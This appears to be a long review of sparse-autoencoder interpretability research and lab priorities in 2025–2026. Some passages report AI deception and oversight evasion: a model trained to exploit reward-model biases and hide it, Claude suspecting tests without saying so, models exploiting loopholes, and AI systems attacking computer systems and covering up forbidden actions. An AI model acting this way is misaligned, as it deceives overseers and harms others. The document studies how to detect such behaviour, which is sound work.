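Researchers who use SAEs to look for new features can also mistake chance results for discoveries. If a researcher compares 16,000 latents on two sets of prompts and accepts any difference that would occur by chance only 1% of the time, about 160 latents will pass even if the sets don't differ. Some of them will have descriptions that sound plausible. Ferrando and colleagues dealt with this by testing new kinds of entity and by steering. Any claim that an SAE has uncovered something should have at least that much evidence behind it.

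SAEs should also be compared with other methods that can make discoveries without labels, which linear probes require. A capable language model can read thousands of transcripts and suggest what is odd about them, and Google DeepMind's team explained Gemini's behaviour around the shutdown script by reading its reasoning. Peng and colleagues give a good argument for why SAEs should be better at discovery than at probing, but much less evidence that SAEs beat these alternatives.

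### Why the studies disagree

Lamsiyah and colleagues found in their survey that many of the apparent contradictions come from comparing different things.

Studies differ most often in their choice of baseline. Jack Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that classifiers built on SAE latents did well, but compared them with probes that saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how much the choice of baseline matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not call it the full explanation for the different results, since both groups tried pooling information across tokens and they differed in other ways, including how they chose latents.

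Studies also give their methods different amounts of help. One system repairs answers that a model got wrong because of a misleading document, but it does this by adjusting the latents towards an answer the researchers already know is correct, on about 255 selected cases per model. This shows that a repair is possible, but it is little evidence that the system could notice and fix an error by itself, so its success rate isn't comparable to that of an ordinary error detector.

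Multilingual applications of SAEs sometimes have opposite goals. One study removes information about language from text representations so that a search in English can find a document in German. CLaS-Bench strengthens the same kind of information to control the language of an answer, so a latent that helps with one task hinders the other.

Even the wording of a prompt can change how useful an SAE appears. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, strengthening a set of sentiment latents raised a classification score by 37 points with one prompt, from a baseline of 45 out of 100, but by only 3 points with another, from a baseline of 86.

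The negative results still matter despite these differences. When a single study tested SAEs and simple methods on the same task with the same labels, the simple methods usually performed better. The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe for a known concept, trying plain activation directions for steering, and using an SAE when a reusable set of features would help with many questions or lead to new ones.

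### What each side should accept

People who defend SAEs should accept that today's dictionaries are neither complete nor unique, and that good reconstruction doesn't show that latents match a model's features. They can reasonably reply that current designs are immature. A new design would be convincing if it found rare features in artificial data without being given the number of active features, and clearly beat all three of Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines on real activations. Failure on the artificial data would be especially hard to explain away, because the true features are known to exist there.

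The random baselines don't show that SAEs capture only noise. Trained SAEs beat them in most comparisons, and researchers have used latents to find things they weren't looking for and then confirmed them by other means. Anyone who thinks the steering results are unfair to simple methods or to SAEs could run the comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose. It would give every method the same labels and the same amount of tuning, and separately vary the dictionary, the way of choosing latents and the rule for when to intervene.

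Testing the discovery claim would take a larger auditing game. Researchers could plant different problems in 40 models and give every team the same access to the weights, the training data and a strong language model as an assistant. A random half of the teams would also get an SAE. The organisers would count the problems each group found in a day and the false alarms it raised. If the SAE teams did no better, the strongest remaining argument for SAEs as a practical tool would be much weaker. If they found many more problems, critics could no longer attribute the advantage to access or lucky examples. Adding a third group with labelled neurons instead of an SAE would also test Cammarata's alternative.

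## Did outside researchers change course after 2025?

If outside researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly because the labs did, many should have dropped them when a leading lab moved away from them. Google DeepMind's team did so in March 2025, when it lowered the priority of SAE research after simpler probes outperformed its SAE-based ones. That December, Nanda and colleagues on the team invited researchers at other companies and universities to adopt their pragmatic approach.

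Some safety researchers close to the labs changed direction in 2025, though several had started to do so before March. Academics who study language models were still publishing on SAEs in the autumn of 2026, and the labs kept using and releasing them.

### What the paper counts can show

A broad count of the year's work comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. The reviewers processed every alignment paper on the preprint site arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. Their page on interpretability, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, has 202 entries under 14 topics, including these:

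| Topic | Papers listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, which includes SAEs | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 |
| Activation engineering, which includes steering | 15 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 11 |
| Comparing models before and after finetuning | 9 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

Sparse coding was still the largest topic in the year Google DeepMind's team turned away from it. Only three papers are listed under pragmatic interpretability, but the team didn't describe its programme under that name until December. Similar work appears under steering, deception detectors, monitoring and model comparison, which together have 46 entries, slightly more than sparse coding.

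These figures are a snapshot, so they can't show a change. A paper from the summer of 2025 may also report work planned in 2024. The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. Their staff estimates are too coarse to help much. For example, they estimate that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on unlearning, and a dozen could leave without taking the total outside that range.

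Counting only SAE papers would mislead in a growing field. Suppose 40 of 100 interpretability papers are about SAEs one year, and 60 of 300 the next. The number of SAE papers has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 40% to 20%.

The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers only studies of SAEs, which limits what it can show about whether researchers changed course. It shows that SAE work continued, since its main text cites more than 20 works dated 2026, but those dates often refer to formal publication. The survey dates OpenAI's paper on large SAEs to 2025 and the study of random transformers to 2026, although both came out as preprints before Google DeepMind's decision. Sorting the studies by these dates would show a burst of SAE research after March 2025, but some of that research happened earlier. Researchers could use the survey's public register of studies to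 redo the count by the date of the first preprint.

The MATS figures on mechanistic interpretability cover trainees from 2023 and early 2024, before the decision. A direct test would compare what applicants to the programme proposed in the rounds just before and after March 2025.

### Researchers who had already moved

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun helped introduce SAEs as an answer to superposition in 2022. In January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's announcement, they and three co-authors published a different approach called parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts.

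The weights θ become a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The method looks for components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the model should need only a few of them on any one input.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the second condition works. Suppose its weights are

W = [2 −1; 1 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The input (1, 0) stands for one fact and (0, 1) for another. Both outputs depend on both inputs, so reading the weights one at a time doesn't separate the two facts. One could split W by rows, into [2 −1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 3]. For the input (1, 0), the first part gives (2, 0) and the second gives (0, 1), so the layer needs both to produce the right output, (2, 1). Splitting by columns gives [2 0; 1 0] and [0 −1; 0 3]. Now the first part gives (2, 1) by itself and the second gives nothing.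 The column split needs one part per fact, so the method prefers it.

In June 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, by then at Goodfire, published a more practical version. It builds each weight matrix from simple pieces that read one direction and write another. A small extra network estimates how much each piece matters for a given input. Training weakens the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises the decomposition if the model's output changes.

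This addresses a weakness of SAEs, which describe what a layer contains but not how the model computed it. It also ties the parts to the original network by requiring them to add up to its weights. But the first two papers tested the idea on small models whose workings the researchers largely knew, so they don't show that it would usefully describe a commercial model.

Others were returning to probes. In February 2025, researchers at Apollo Research published a study of linear probes that detect strategic deception. A probe trained on simple pairs of honest and dishonest statements also worked on more realistic cases. This study too came before Google DeepMind's announcement, so the decision can't explain why either group began, though it might have encouraged both to continue.

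### Following a mentor into new topics

The work of Nanda's trainees is better evidence of influence. His team said in March 2025 that it would shift to comparing models and studying models that write out long reasoning, and projects he supervised at MATS soon covered both.

In October 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, including Nanda, tried a very simple form of model diffing on models that researchers had finetuned for a narrow purpose. They gave the original and the finetuned model the same unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first few tokens:

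v = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

When the researchers steered the finetuned model with this difference, it wrote text resembling its finetuning data. A model trained on invented facts about baking, for example, would write about baking. An investigator could therefore learn the subject of the finetuning without seeing the data. But mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed most of the effect, so these artificial models may be easier to audit than real ones.

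Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Nanda and Arthur Conmy studied how individual sentences in a reasoning model's chain of thought affect its final answer. They cut off the chain of thought just before a sentence, had the model continue many times from there, and compared the final answers with those it gave when the sentence was left in place. If the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time with a different one, the sentence matters a lot. The method, called resampling, accounts for the randomness of long reasoning by measuring it, and doesn't require an SAE.

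These projects fit the claim that a lab redirected outside work, and they suggest it did so mainly through supervision. Trainees choose a mentor partly for his research interests, so when Nanda's changed, theirs would have changed too, even if none had read the March post.

Some model diffing work still used SAEs. OpenAI's 2025 study of "persona features", which Arb Research lists among the company's main safety outputs, used an SAE to find out why finetuning on bad advice in one area can make a model misbehave in others. The team looked for latents that became more active after the finetuning. One represented morally dubious characters, and steering with it could increase or suppress the misbehaviour.

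### Academics, companies and a second Gemma Scope

Academics who study language had less reason to follow Google DeepMind. Its team asked whether SAEs help with AI safety, but many of the studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues collected are about how models represent language. Researchers have used SAEs to locate grammatical tense, to compare Chinese and English constructions, and to study Italian models and speech. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents the past tense the same way in two languages isn't necessarily trying to build a better classifier, so it matters less that a linear probe beat SAEs on harmful prompts. These researchers still need to show that the latents mean what they seem to mean.

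Goodfire pursued several directions. Its researchers reproduced Anthropic's circuit tracing, developed parameter decomposition and, in November 2026, argued for neurons as units of analysis, openly rejecting the method Anthropic had popularised. Goodfire also had investors' money for work that an independent researcher could not afford. It announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's post, and Anthropic was among the investors. By late 2026 Goodfire could also influence the labs, since OpenAI had discussed buying or working with it, according to The Information.

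Google DeepMind meanwhile made it easier to keep using SAEs. In December 2025, the month of its pragmatic manifesto, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and some cross-layer transcoders. The team stored about 110 million gigabytes of data to make it, over five times as much as for the first release.

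In this release, the team also addressed some known flaws by including versions finetuned for the chat models and training its SAEs with the Matryoshka technique, which came from outside the labs.

The team said it had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hoped the tools would help others. This is consistent with its earlier advice, which still recommended SAEs for exploring strange behaviour. For a university group, though, the release was hard to distinguish in practice from encouragement to work on SAEs. In 2026 a doctoral student could download a professionally trained SAE for any layer of Gemma 3, but would have had to build most alternatives, apart from probes and simple steering vectors.

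Anthropic's trainees also kept improving SAEs. Even a short transcript activates thousands of latents, many of them about syntax. To address this, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the residual stream over each user or assistant turn and trained an SAE on the averages, as they reported in the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*.

In one example, the model answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the right answer is 88). The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top latent of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new latents as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the new latents, compared with 95% using ordinary latents, which often preserve specific words. A month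 earlier, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner had reported in the same bulletin on how to predict which features will steer a model. The two projects suggest that the lab had not given up on the method.

### Anthropic opens circuit tracing to others

The labs also kept giving outside researchers new things to study. In May 2025 Michael Hanna and colleagues in Anthropic's fellows programme released free software for circuit tracing. Anthropic's original attribution graphs were of Claude, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. The new software let anyone make graphs for small open models and view them on Neuronpedia. For Gemma 2, it used transcoders from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release.

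Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows a good use for replication. The researchers chose a mechanism that others had already explained, so they could compare the attribution graph with a known answer, which Anthropic's own examples mostly lacked.

In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published a joint report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They compared their results with attribution graphs, discussed the method's limitations and suggested further research. Nanda was a co-author, five months after his team's announcement. This is evidence against the idea that researchers split in March 2025 into those who used such methods and those who didn't. Outside researchers also helped evaluate a lab's method soon after its release, which had taken longer with SAEs.

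### Activations turned into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that could replace SAEs for some purposes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of rebuilding an activation but replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. The system has two modules:

1. The **activation verbalizer** is a copy of the model under study. It receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
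2. The **activation reconstructor** is a copy of the model's earlier layers. It reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

If h is the activation, z the description and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error in the usual way, but the verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement because its descriptions consist of separate words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to a better reconstruction more likely.

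This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. A verbalizer that started as a copy of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries written by Claude and added a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. The system explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this preparation and 60–80% after full training. Anthropic says the descriptions also became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

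An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The more systematic test reused the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Developers had trained it on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes to exploit a supposed bias towards chocolate. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if it traced the odd behaviours to known errors in reward models.

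Agents with the new tool sometimes found this root cause without any access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier methods. SAEs didn't reliably improve the results in any version of the test. They had latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting those biases. The new tool also helped agents that could search all of the training data, because those agents looked mainly in data from the later stages. When agents could search only the data from the first stage, which included the invented documents, a search for "reward model" often found the answer almost immediately, and the new tool added nothing.

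This is a useful negative result for SAEs, because discovering the unexpected was supposed to be their strength. But the verbalizer had an advantage. The researchers trained both tools on general text, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model and so already contained what that model had learned, which an SAE does not. An auditor would have this advantage in practice too, so the comparison is a fair test of the tools, but it is weaker evidence of which method describes activations better. The researchers also tried only one deceptive model, and a verbalizer trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models.

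The descriptions can also be wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on neighbouring words. But a verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE latent can also have a bad label, but a researcher can check the label against when the latent is active, whereas it is much harder to find out which part of an activation led to a particular sentence.

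The team tested in three ways whether the descriptions could show that Claude suspected a test without saying so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the team made the evaluations more realistic. Steering the model in one direction increased these mentions, and steering it in the other reduced them. The descriptions flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. In real coding sessions the rate was 4%, or 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The pattern is convincing, though the researchers warn against treating the percentages as a measure of how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

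Anthropic released its training code and versions of the tool for open models, so outsiders can extend it as they did SAEs. Once again, outsiders were working on a method before a lab made it famous. An independent researcher, Chalnev, came up with a very similar pair of modules at the same time, and others had already trained models to answer questions about activations.

### A lens and two quick improvements

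Anthropic's other new tool of 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table whose entries each give how much one output changes when one input changes slightly. Researchers build the lens by averaging these tables over many token positions. Multiplying a new activation by the average table indicates which words the activation is pushing the model towards, even if the model never writes them.

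Suppose that at one layer, raising the first number of an activation by 1 usually raises the score of "spider" by 3. If the first number is 2, the readout gives "spider" a score of 6. The question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" doesn't contain the word "spider", and neither does the answer, "8", but a good lens might show "spider" at a layer in between.

Averaging causes a problem because some positions give very noisy slopes. If 90% of positions give a slope of 3 and the other 10% give −20, the average is only 0.7, and the spider almost disappears. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe two improvements. The R-lens, from researchers outside Anthropic, changes how the slopes are calculated so that fewer errors build up on the way back to the early layers. The J++ lens, by an Anthropic fellow, adopts this change and also sorts activations into clusters. It fits a separate table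 to each cluster, then combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In the example, discarding the noisy 10% restores the slope of 3. The result is still one table per layer, so it can replace the original without other changes. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the middle steps of a model's reasoning better than both earlier lenses.

The lens spread quickly. By November 2026, Shone and Dunlap were using its readouts to choose neurons for safety tests, and Neuronpedia had a public demonstration. The code was open and the lens had a small, clear flaw that newcomers could try to fix, much like shrinkage in the original SAEs. So even as Anthropic moved away from complete reverse engineering, outside researchers kept starting projects based on its tools. The lens is also less ambitious than an SAE, because it reads out words and isn't meant to list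 every feature.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a turn to near-term safety work that had begun at Anthropic about a year earlier. The team has also begun to study models' reasoning at several levels of abstraction.

Lindsey first argues that changes in the models make it more urgent to examine activations directly. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and he expects this to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

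The other pressure comes from incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have helped investigate some of these cases, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and investigators need an answer within weeks, so a complete account of the network that might take ten years doesn't help them.

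One early commentary, Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), appeared in China five days later. It says Anthropic's team doesn't consider its monitoring of activations reliable enough to be a main safeguard, but uses it to catch problems that other methods may miss. According to the commentary, researchers investigate the cause of bad behaviour by changing the context, resampling the model's reasoning and looking for the components involved, and AI agents have begun to help with the last step. The commentary calls the change a possible paradigm shift, but stresses that Anthropic is keeping its basic research on how models think and generalise. It also suggests, without quoting anyone on the team, that researchers had come to see complete reverse engineering as extremely difficult.

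Resampling is a small example of outside researchers influencing a lab. Bogdan and colleagues developed their version in a training programme outside Anthropic, and Bogdan later joined the company's work on natural language autoencoders.

Lindsey's announcement is too recent to have redirected anyone. Outsiders could have noticed the change earlier from the team's 2026 publications, which makes its effect even harder to date. If the announcement does influence outside researchers, the effect should first appear in what trainees propose during 2027.

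### What else changed at the same time

In January and February 2025, other researchers reported discouraging results about SAEs: they did worse than simple methods at steering and probing, they did not find a unique set of features, and they produced readable latents even from networks with random weights. Google DeepMind's post followed in March, so someone who stopped working on SAEs that spring could have been responding to the post or to any of the earlier results.

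Reasoning models also became widely available between late 2024 and early 2025. Their long reasoning is hard to study with SAEs, which gave researchers a good reason to try other methods regardless of what Google DeepMind recommended. Models had also begun to recognise tests and exploit loopholes, which made auditing and monitoring more attractive.

These explanations predict different timing. If Google DeepMind's decision were the main cause, most of the movement should have come after March 2025 and been strongest among people close to the team. It was strongest there, but Sharkey's group and Apollo's work on probes were early. If the negative results and new models mattered more, people should have moved at different times, starting with those who followed the research most closely. That fits the known cases better. But those people were also the most likely to hear the lab's views before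 it published them, so private influence before March remains possible.

Hiring also blurs the line between outsiders and labs. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels were at MIT when they led the 2025 study that found little use for SAE probes. By December 2025 Engels was a co-author of Google DeepMind's pragmatic manifesto, and by May 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic, helping to lead the work on natural language autoencoders. Bilal Chughtai moved from Apollo, where he worked on deception probes, to Google DeepMind. Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote one of the first SAE papers as an outsider, later worked on Anthropic's circuit tracing. When researchers like these join a lab, a count of papers by affiliation shows less outside research, even if they keep working on the same ideas. They may also bring those ideas into the lab, and its next announcement then looks to everyone else like a change of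 direction from above.
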